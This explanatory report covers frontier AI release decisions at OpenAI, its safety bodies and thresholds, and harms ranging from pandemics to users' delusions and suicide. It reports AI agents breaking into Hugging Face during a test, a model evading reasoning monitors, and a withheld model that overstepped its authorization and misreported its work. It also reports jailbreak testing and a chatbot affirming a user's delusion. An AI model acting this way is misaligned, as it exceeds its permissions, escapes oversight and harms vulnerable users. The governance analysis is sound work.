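# Which harms should stop the release of a frontier AI model, from weapons of mass destruction to chatbot users' mental health

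## What is a release decision, and what range of harm can it face?

A release decision is an AI developer's judgement about whether, when and on what conditions people outside the company may use a new model. The hardest of these decisions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls AI "general-purpose" when it can perform a wide variety of tasks. The same model may debug a program for one person, summarise a virology paper for another and discuss a divorce with a third. According to the report, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and no developer can list in advance everything they will ask for.

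Developers therefore set up a release gate, a review that a model must pass before release, overseen by people with the power to delay or refuse it. Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such arrangements are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law.

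### One release, from training to monitoring

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. It published enough about the preceding weeks for an outsider to follow the decision to release it.

OpenAI first trained Astra on filtered data from many sources and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach it to reason before answering. During a cybersecurity test, other OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it better isolated its training computers.

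Capability tests show what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the most out of it. Developers compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the developer says it must add stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for the gravest risks, sets thresholds at two levels, High and Critical. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical ability in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level because, with the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build attacks on them without a person guiding each step.

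Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because the test material is public, the model may have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by human experts, it also built an attack that ran commands on a computer once the browser opened a single file. OpenAI treats these scores as a lower bound, because longer runs or better tools might reveal more capability. That is why "cannot rule out" was enough for OpenAI to slow down.

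OpenAI then chose several safeguards for Astra, meaning measures that lower the chance or size of a harm. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. In one test, attacker programs wrote prompts to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, and Astra refused 91.5% of them, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison slightly favors Astra because OpenAI had instructed the attackers to beat its earlier models. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and a slower reasoning model reads those and blocks dangerous replies. OpenAI also restricts access. The model still has the dangerous abilities, and the safeguards mostly control who can use them. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept attack under the standard safeguards, and 92% for vetted security defenders with special access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6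 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests and protections.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and there is always some. About one in twelve of those trick prompts got past the refusals, though the test left out the other layers of safeguards. OpenAI's own searches found new ways around the safeguards, and it added fixes for them. Four outside firms also searched and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. Astra sometimes evaded the systems that monitor its reasoning when testers told it to.

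Whether all this is acceptable is a matter of judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, commits it to weighing the scale and probability of harm and to withholding a model whose residual risk is too high. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. This standard has no numerical threshold, and reasonable people could read the same test results and disagree about whether the risk is small enough.

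OpenAI follows a fixed process to approve a model. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it. The board's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the leadership and can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

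After launch, OpenAI's automated monitors can pause a conversation in which the model seems to be acting outside its instructions, and staff can restrict or ban accounts that show a pattern of dangerous requests. OpenAI concedes that the monitors may miss things and that harm can occur before they intervene. The evidence behind the release decision can also change. On September 22, the company corrected Astra's published scores on a set of health tests because it had set up the original runs incorrectly.

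The stages overlap. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. A big change to an existing model's conditions of use, such as publishing its weights (the numbers that make it work), can require another review.

### Misuse and user harm

Two invented cases show how differently a released model can hurt people.

In one case, a stranger with some laboratory training wants to make a pathogen and asks the model for help. This is misuse, which means deliberately using a model to harm others. The model's answer doesn't injure anyone by itself. The stranger still has to obtain materials, grow the organism, find out why earlier batches failed and release the result, and each step is a chance to stop the attack. The victims may never have used a chatbot. OpenAI worries more about sustained, tailored troubleshooting than about one bad answer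 getting through, because it expects an attacker to need help repeatedly.

A vaccine researcher asks many of the same questions as a weapon-maker. Knowledge of virology is dual-use, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. The abilities that could help a weapon-maker also speed up drug discovery and diagnosis, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Refusing every such question protects the public but also denies the researcher help, which is why OpenAI vets some life-science organisations and gives them wider access.

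In the other case, a lonely user tells a chatbot that the neighbours are sending him coded messages through the television. The chatbot agrees that the pattern is striking and asks what the latest message was. He comes back every night, more certain each time. This is user harm, meaning harm to the person using the model that is caused or worsened by how the model behaves. The chatbot harms him by being attentive and agreeable, which is how it behaves with everyone. A filter for bomb recipes would find nothing to block, and vetting the user wouldn't help much because he has no bad intent.

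Warmth in a chatbot is dual-use in a looser sense, because it may comfort one user and foster dependence in another. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* presents ChatGPT as a supportive space for people to work through their feelings, and also lists emotional reliance on AI among the problems the company is trying to reduce.

Some harms fit neither description. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no malicious user behind them, and the victim was an outside company. OpenAI plans separately for harm done by a misaligned model, one that pursues something its developer and user did not intend. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report separates malicious use, malfunctions (in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits), and wider harms to society. Harm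 done by a misaligned model falls under malfunctions, which is a broader class. The lonely user's case is harder to classify, because a chatbot that affirms his delusion may be working much as its makers built it to.

### Five respects in which harms differ

Severity is how bad one occurrence is, from an upsetting evening to millions of deaths.

Probability is the chance that the harm happens because of the model. A developer can estimate it from usage records for common harms, but has to infer it from tests and expert opinion for an attack that has never happened.

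The number of people exposed is the number the harm could reach. For user harm, these are the model's users, so even a rare problem can affect many people. If a model has 700 million users, a problem that affects one in 100,000 in a given week would affect 7,000 people. For misuse, the number of users hardly matters, because one attacker may be enough and everyone within reach of the attack is exposed.

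Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm. A user may recover from bad advice, and a company can restore files from a backup, but nobody can recall a virus that has begun to spread.

Finally, harms differ in whether they occur in one event or are spread over many, which can determine what a rule covers. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes, among the risks the company must assess, a model contributing to more than 50 deaths "arising from a single incident". That description plainly covers sixty deaths in one attack but, on an ordinary reading, not sixty deaths in sixty different homes over a year.

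One could try to summarize all this as a single number, the expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a pandemic that kills a million people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Now suppose a flaw in how the model talks to people in despair leads to the death of one in seven million users each year. With 700 million users, that is also 100 deaths a year.

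The two expected tolls are equal, but they may justify different decisions. The deaths among users happen every year, so in principle someone can count them, change the model and see whether the count falls. The pandemic would almost certainly not happen in any given year, so a year without one would be very little evidence about whether the estimate was right. If the true chance were one in 1,000, the expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, but ten years without a pandemic would still be likely. Multiplying the chance by the number of deaths also leaves out whether the deaths come all at once. Many people think a million deaths at once is worse than a million spread over centuries, because a society can absorb scattered losses that would break it if they came together.

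### From a bad conversation to a pandemic

The harms fall into six levels of severity. The least severe is a bad conversation, in which someone who has just lost a job gets a glib or preachy answer, feels worse and closes the chat.

Lasting dependence is more serious, as when a user turns to the chatbot every evening and gradually stops calling friends. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a test of its models for replies that encourage "unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT". According to the Irish Examiner, the *International AI Safety Report* cites evidence that some users of AI companions develop "pathological" dependence.

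The next harm is suicide. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that a California couple sued OpenAI for wrongful death after their teenage son killed himself in April 2025, following long exchanges with ChatGPT. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, and it is hard to establish how much a chatbot contributes to any one death.

A shooting harms people other than the user. A man might, for example, use a chatbot to choose a target and plan his approach. OpenAI tests whether its models assist with planning violent attacks, including in conversations where no single message reveals the intention. Such a case is misuse if the attacker arrived with a plan, but it may also involve user harm if the chatbot fed a delusion that led him to it.

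OpenAI's scenarios for a large cyberattack include an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. The most severe harm in the range is a pandemic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the example of a model that helps an expert create a new biological agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, which OpenAI thinks "could cause millions of deaths".

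The table sets the six steps against the five respects. The entries are rough judgements, and those on probability are the weakest.

| Step | Severity of one case | Probability | People exposed | Reversible? | One event or many? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad conversation | A user upset or misled | High across all users | All users | Usually | Many |
| Lasting dependence | Months or years of a narrower life | Low for any one user | All users, some much more than others | Often, but slowly | Many |
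| Suicide | One death | Very low for any one user | Mainly users already at risk | No | Many, one at a time |
| Shooting | Several deaths, perhaps dozens | Very low for any one user | People near the attacker | No | One |
| Large cyberattack | Billions of dollars, possibly lives | Uncertain | Everyone who relies on the system | In part | One, or a linked series |
| Pandemic | Up to millions of deaths | Uncertain, probably very low | Nearly everyone | No | One |

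Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, told O'Brien that the committee deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from bioweapons to chatbots' effects on people's mental health. Should one release review cover all these harms, or should catastrophic risk have a separate review?

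## Who can stop a release, and for which harms have they used that power?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can, at least on paper, stop a release over any of the harms in this report, whether the model might help someone make a pathogen or worsen a user's delusions. The committee has formally asked for a delay at least twice, but the public doesn't know over which harms. In the best-reported dispute about users' mental health, the objections came from advisers who had no power to stop a release.

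### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

OpenAI's approval chain runs from the Safety Advisory Group to the leadership to the board's committee. In an early version from December 2023, chief executive Sam Altman and his team would decide whether to release a system, and the board could reverse their decision, according to Firstpost's *Who's the boss?* (2023).

In 2026, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which he co-founded. GPT-4 had reached users in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board reviewed it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, so the board's review came too late to prevent that launch. Campbell didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she thought the company needed reliable habits in place before the technology became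 more powerful.

The Safety Advisory Group takes its formal duties from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers only the gravest risks. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an update on OpenAI's governance by lawyers at two advocacy groups, the group determines which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. These duties don't extend to a chatbot's effect on a lonely user, though members of the group may well discuss it. The wording in OpenAI's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is looser. The company "may" take its determinations to the group, and the committee oversees them.

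Teams lower in OpenAI's hierarchy do most of the safety work, and the people at the top mostly judge the evidence those teams produce. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the Musk trial that about 200 people work on safety at the company (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Separate teams build guardrails, run the preparedness tests, train models to follow human values and write the rules for how models should behave.

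### How the committee gained its power

The committee began with much less authority than it has now. When OpenAI's board set it up in May 2024, it could only make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it, and five of the company's technical and policy leaders were members, including the heads of preparedness and security. Altman, the chief executive, was also a member, so he was in effect helping to review his own company's safety decisions.

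In September 2024, Altman left the committee, which could previously only make recommendations but now gained the power to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

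According to OpenAI, company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee receives regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after launch. It also meets OpenAI's safety and security teams. The committee still learns about a model largely from the company that wants to release it, so its independence depends partly on how well it can question what it hears.

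The committee still had four members in November 2025. On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and has evaluated frontier models for the US government. He remains a senior adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

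The committee now has five members, if nobody has left. Two are AI researchers, which should help it assess capability tests. None is a clinician, judging by the careers OpenAI lists, so the committee would need to rely on other people's expertise to assess evidence about delusion or suicide.

### What the attorneys general secured

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan because OpenAI's parent was a charity. After several young people who had used ChatGPT died, the attorneys general warned OpenAI's board about user harm during the review, writing, "The recent deaths are unacceptable," according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025).

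The two offices allowed the restructuring in October, with conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee under the nonprofit rather than the new company. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. On those issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests.

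The clause that matters most here lets the committee require safeguards or halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". For example, if a model passed every test for weapons and cyberattacks but tended to agree with delusional users in long conversations, the Preparedness Framework's thresholds would provide no grounds for stopping it. The committee could still halt its release if the problem counted as a safety issue.

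However, the memorandum doesn't define "safety and security". Kolter reads the phrase broadly, but another chair could read it more narrowly. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has never published its interpretation. The clause that deals most directly with user harm is the vaguest. It commits OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others", but sets no standard and names no one to judge whether the measures are enough. The detailed provisions are about who controls the company, even though young users' deaths had prompted the September warning.

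The attorneys general also did not get the power to block a model. California's attorney general must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can attend all the company board's meetings. Almost every other director sat on both boards, which made it harder for the nonprofit to act as a check. The two states therefore required a second director to serve only the nonprofit within a year. Christiano seems to be that director. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but according to the Foundation's announcement, he is a non-voting observer on the company's. He meets the condition in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI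 recapitalization* (2025), which requires two such directors, including the committee's chair. California's text requires a "current" director, so on a strict reading Christiano might not qualify, because he wasn't a director when OpenAI signed it.

Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's later testimony is some evidence against that view.

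### When OpenAI has held a model back

Days after the agreements, Kolter told O'Brien, of the Associated Press, that his concerns included bioweapons, mental health, cyberattacks, theft of a model's weights and AI agents that leak data after reading malicious text. He wouldn't say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

On May 12, 2026, Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, according to the trial transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. He said the committee had also asked many other times for information or data before its final review, and that those requests had delayed a model too. He said the company hadn't pushed back.

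Counting formal vetoes would understate the committee's power, because it can hold up a launch by repeatedly asking for more tests without refusing the release. But Kolter didn't say in his testimony which models the committee delayed or why, so both formal requests might have concerned bioweapons, or both mental health.

The delays that OpenAI has explained in public give a better idea of which harms have mattered, although the committee's part in them is usually unclear. In July 2025, Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". Aidan Clark, who led the research, explained the extra caution: "This one can't be deprecated." He meant that OpenAI could not withdraw the model once people had copies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).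 The case for stopping a release beforehand is stronger when the release is harder to reverse.

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed both the development and the release of GPT-6 Astra over cyberattacks. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the White House of the delay. Some larger training runs for later versions of Astra stayed on hold until August 28 while OpenAI set stricter security requirements for them. OpenAI released Astra the following week. The committee can halt any release on safety grounds, so the launch implies that it was satisfied or at least chose not to intervene.

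OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. In late September 2026 Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorization, or for how it reported its work to users. Her statement, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, doesn't mention the committee.

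Jain described a trade-off behind the decision. Users want an agent that keeps working when it meets an obstacle, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. But some obstacles are there on purpose. An agent that can't open a file might helpfully look for another copy, or it might overstep by using someone else's password. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had good reason to worry about models that try too hard to get past obstacles.

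Like the break-in, the behavior that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was neither misuse nor user harm. The decision shows that OpenAI will withhold a model over ordinary behavior, even without finding that it could help kill thousands of people. That weakens the claim that only crossing a catastrophic threshold can stop a launch. In principle, OpenAI could make a similar judgement about how a model treats distressed users.

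Mental health was not the reason for any of these public decisions, though, or for the wider slowdown in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, was also releasing models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, amid a string of cyber incidents at the major laboratories.

This pattern supports only tentative conclusions. Companies have a reason to publicize a delay caused by a model's remarkable hacking ability, because the news also advertises the model. They have less reason to announce that a chatbot was making people ill. They may also routinely fix harms to users during training, long before they have to decide whether to cancel a launch.

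### The well-being council and adult mode

The clearest case of experts objecting over user harm involved a product feature. In October 2025, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotic content to adults, writing, "We are not the elected moral police of the world." Hours earlier, OpenAI had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on well-being and AI.

OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and its members objected unanimously. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, and warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it planned to go ahead. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic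 mode* relays this account from The Wall Street Journal.

Data supported the council's fears about minors. OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that error rate across all of them would have let about 12 million past the age check. Even if only a small fraction of them had sought out erotic chats, that would have been many teenagers.

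The other objection, that users could become dependent on the chatbot, applied to adults too, so better age checks would not have answered it. OpenAI employees had raised the risks of compulsive use, increasingly extreme content and chatbots displacing real relationships. A company can measure how often it mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult and wait until the rate falls, but it's much harder to say how much dependence among adults would be too much.

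In early March 2026, OpenAI postponed adult mode indefinitely. It said it wanted to focus on other products first, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay. It still intended to launch the feature eventually.

The council may have influenced this outcome, but it didn't decide it. OpenAI was ready to proceed despite the council's unanimous objection, and it gave commercial priorities as the main reason for stopping. The case for launching was also partly commercial, because Altman had suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue. The council cannot enforce the delay if OpenAI's priorities change again.

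The Safety and Security Committee could perhaps have imposed its own delay. Its authority covers the "deployment" of models, and adult mode would have changed what people could do with an existing product. The contract between the nonprofit and the company determines whether such a change counts as a safety and security decision. It probably would on Kolter's broad reading, but on a narrower one it would be a content policy that management can settle alone.

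| Body | Power over a release | Harms it considers | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Recommends | Severe harms under the Preparedness Framework | Its individual recommendations are confidential |
| OpenAI's leadership | Decides | Any | Slowed Astra and postponed adult mode |
| Safety and Security Committee | Can delay or halt | "Safety and security", which on Kolter's account includes mental health | Two formal requests for delay, over harms it hasn't named |
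| Well-being council | Advises | Users' well-being | Objected unanimously to adult mode |

The body with the most expertise on mental health therefore has the least power. That may be defensible, since outside advisers aren't legally responsible for the company. But it means that experts who warn about user harm need someone with authority to act on the warning.

### What confidentiality hides

The committee's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how it weighs one kind of harm against another, whether it has ever discussed adult mode, or whether it would treat a rise in suicidal conversations as a reason to stop a model. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of why a model came close to failing a bioweapons test could help an attacker, and members may speak more freely in private. But these would be weak reasons for keeping the committee's terms of reference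 secret.

Those terms are also mostly not public. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority and the contract language that gives it an approval right. The committee's members are all part-time, and the same lawyers found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. At the Musk trial, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". These lawyers are critics of the restructuring, and the committee may have help that isn't public. Without staff, a handful of part-time directors would struggle to examine both virology tests and clinical evidence.

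The decisions that mattered in the Hugging Face break-in came before any release. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on July 4, the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. The attack on Hugging Face came later that month. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation.

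Staff departures have made OpenAI's internal debate harder to follow. The head of safety systems announced in July that he was leaving, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics and reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist, left in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* cautions that people leave jobs for many reasons and that nothing connects these departures to a shared disagreement. Users don't learn which researchers wanted more tests or how often an objection changed a launch.

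In November 2026, OpenAI began giving four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to some of its internal models, data and staff as "embedded assessors". They are assigned to study whether models act against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's monitoring would detect this, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Their work could produce useful evidence about failures like the one that held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but it is less likely to reveal much about how OpenAI handles users' emotional reliance.

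Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Internal messages would probably show who objected to a launch and what happened to the objection.

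A court can demand records that a company wants to keep private. Kolter revealed the two formal delays in testimony, six months after declining to discuss the subject with a reporter. California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company named its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture put growth ahead of safety. If the state obtains internal documents through the case, they may show what the committee knew before the break-in and whether it tried to intervene.

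## Why do developers' written thresholds cover mainly catastrophic harm?

OpenAI designed its written thresholds to cover mainly catastrophic harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. As a result, its Safety and Security Committee may consider how a model affects distressed users, but the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify how bad the effect must be before a model needs stronger protections. Other leading developers have made much the same choice. The developers differ most over manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its thresholds in 2025 and Google DeepMind later added to its own.

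### What the Preparedness Framework covers

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers only severe harm. In a footnote, OpenAI explains that it set the threshold at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage so that the most severe risks receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". It adds that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms. The earlier *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) was vaguer about deaths, referring to the severe harm or death of "many individuals". A disaster that killed 300 people might have met that threshold, but it would meet the current one only if it also did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

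Developers have a good reason to keep a separate list of catastrophic risks. Common harms produce complaints, lawsuits and usage data, which a company can hardly ignore. A pandemic that hasn't happened produces none of these, so it could easily get less attention if the same people handled every risk in one queue. But this is a weaker reason for having no written thresholds for other harms. The framework commits OpenAI to holding back a model with dangerous capabilities until its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's remark about its other safety work contains no such commitment, and a reader can't tell from it what result would delay a launch.

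OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability. Biological and chemical capabilities could help someone make a weapon, cybersecurity capabilities could help someone attack computer systems on a large scale, and AI self-improvement could speed up AI research until people can no longer oversee it properly. A model reaches the High threshold in one of these areas if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. For self-improvement, High means the model helps every OpenAI researcher about as much as a strong mid-career research engineer would.

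OpenAI's framework also lists "research categories", which could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. They include a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to underperform deliberately in safety tests, and to help with nuclear or radiological weapons. The harm from nuclear weapons is clearly severe enough, but OpenAI put them on this list partly because it can't fully study their development without access to classified information.

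The three tracked categories all concern what a model can do when someone deliberately tries to draw out its capabilities. OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best tools available, because a determined attacker would try to get around refusals. But a distressed user is affected by how the ordinary product behaves in normal use. A change that made ChatGPT more flattering might not improve its virology or hacking at all. The framework applies only to updates with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, so a change like this probably wouldn't trigger a review.

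### Does mental-health harm pass OpenAI's five tests?

OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's framework doesn't apply these tests to chatbots' effects on mental health, but one can apply them to the case of the lonely user whose chatbot agreed that his neighbours were sending him messages. The results depend on whether one counts a single death or the total across hundreds of millions of users.

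A risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm. Mental-health harm meets this test. A chatbot could confirm a user's false belief, the user could come to trust it more than his family, and he could reach a crisis before anyone helps him. Even a low rate of such cases could kill thousands of people, since one death a year for every 350,000 users would mean 2,000 deaths a year among 700 million users. The true rate may be far lower, but the test requires only a causal path.

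Whether harm to users' mental health can be measured is more disputed. OpenAI requires capability tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". It already checks whether its models' replies encourage emotional dependence, which is relevant. But this is a tendency rather than a capability, and it isn't clear how closely a better score would correspond to fewer people being harmed. Tests for biological weapons risk have a similar weakness, because there has been no AI-assisted pandemic to check them against, but they do follow the stages an attacker would have to complete, from the idea to the release of the weapon.

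One death falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but two thousand deaths in a year might meet it, because the definition doesn't require them to happen in one event. A psychotic breakdown might also count as a "grave injury", a term OpenAI doesn't define. The company's Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, but the losses must come from a single incident, so scattered deaths among users could meet the definition of severe harm without meeting this threshold.

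A risk is net new if nobody could have brought about the same outcome with the tools available in about 2021. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if its scale or cost is new, or if a new kind of attacker can cause it. People became deluded, dependent and suicidal long before chatbots, but it is arguably new that hundreds of millions of people can have a companion that talks at any hour, agrees with almost anything and costs next to nothing. OpenAI already applies this broad definition to the risks it tracks. Its High threshold for biology covers novices making *known* threats, and one of its worries about hacking is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack.

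The last test is whether the severe harm is felt immediately or can't feasibly be remedied. Nobody can reverse a suicide, but 2,000 deaths would build up over a year, and OpenAI could in principle notice the problem and change the model before the total got that high. This is the best reason for leaving mental-health harm out of the framework, but it depends on OpenAI noticing in time, and the change would come too late for the people who had already died.

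| Test | One user's death | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries among users |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | There is a clear path to the death | Passes, though the rate is uncertain |
| Measurable | Disputed | Disputed |
| Severe | Fails | Disputed, because the harms are scattered |
| Net new | Disputed | Disputed, but the new scale helps the case |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Passes | Disputed, because OpenAI may be able to intervene partway |

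Mental-health harm doesn't clearly meet all five of OpenAI's tests, whether deaths are counted one at a time or together. One death is irremediable but not severe, while thousands of deaths may be severe but preventable once the first ones come to light. Lowering the bar for severity from thousands of deaths to 50 wouldn't be enough for the harm to qualify. OpenAI would also have to accept that a harm can be net new because of its scale, and that a slow accumulation of deaths can be irremediable.

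OpenAI has allowed some latitude in applying its tests. It made self-improvement a category of its own because the risk was "potentially irremediable", a weaker claim than the test seems to require. With similar latitude, mental-health harm could reasonably be a research category, since those don't have to pass every test. The framework's safeguards would still be a poor fit, because OpenAI designs them to stop a malicious user or a misaligned model, and harm to the lonely user may involve neither.

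### How persuasion left the framework

OpenAI once had thresholds for a model's influence on the people who talk to it. In 2023, it tracked persuasion alongside weapons, hacking and model autonomy. It defined each level by the kind of human persuasion a model could supply at almost no cost. A Low model was about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, and a Medium one matched an op-ed in a reputable newspaper or a conversation with a typical stranger. A High model matched a "country-wide change agent" and could dramatically affect elections. A Critical model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest.

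OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored Medium or below once safeguards were in place, so a High score for persuasion alone could have stopped a launch. OpenAI admitted that all its thresholds were speculative. It also promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that had not yet been identified.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework and did not make it a research category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company would instead address persuasion through limits on political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer assess models for this risk before release.

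OpenAI explained in its framework why it left out persuasion. It argued that many problems with AI persuasion need solutions from society as a whole, and pointed to its work on standards and state laws that would help people identify AI-generated content. It also said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria, and referred readers to its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths, injuries and financial losses. That definition wouldn't count the great damage a model could do to a democracy by swinging a national election.

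In the same passage, OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities", including their effect on emotional well-being. So the company considered chatbots' emotional effects when it set the framework's scope, and excluded them along with election interference.

The critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Shyam Krishna, who works on AI policy at the research institute RAND Europe, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a problem for society and regulators, or for its own usage rules. He mostly described the change rather than criticizing it, and called AI's power to persuade in politics "still a contested issue". Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at Brookings, was more critical, saying that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous to individuals such as children or those with low AI literacy". Her objection comes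 closest to user harm, because it concerns the serious damage a model can do to one person even if it doesn't sway a country.

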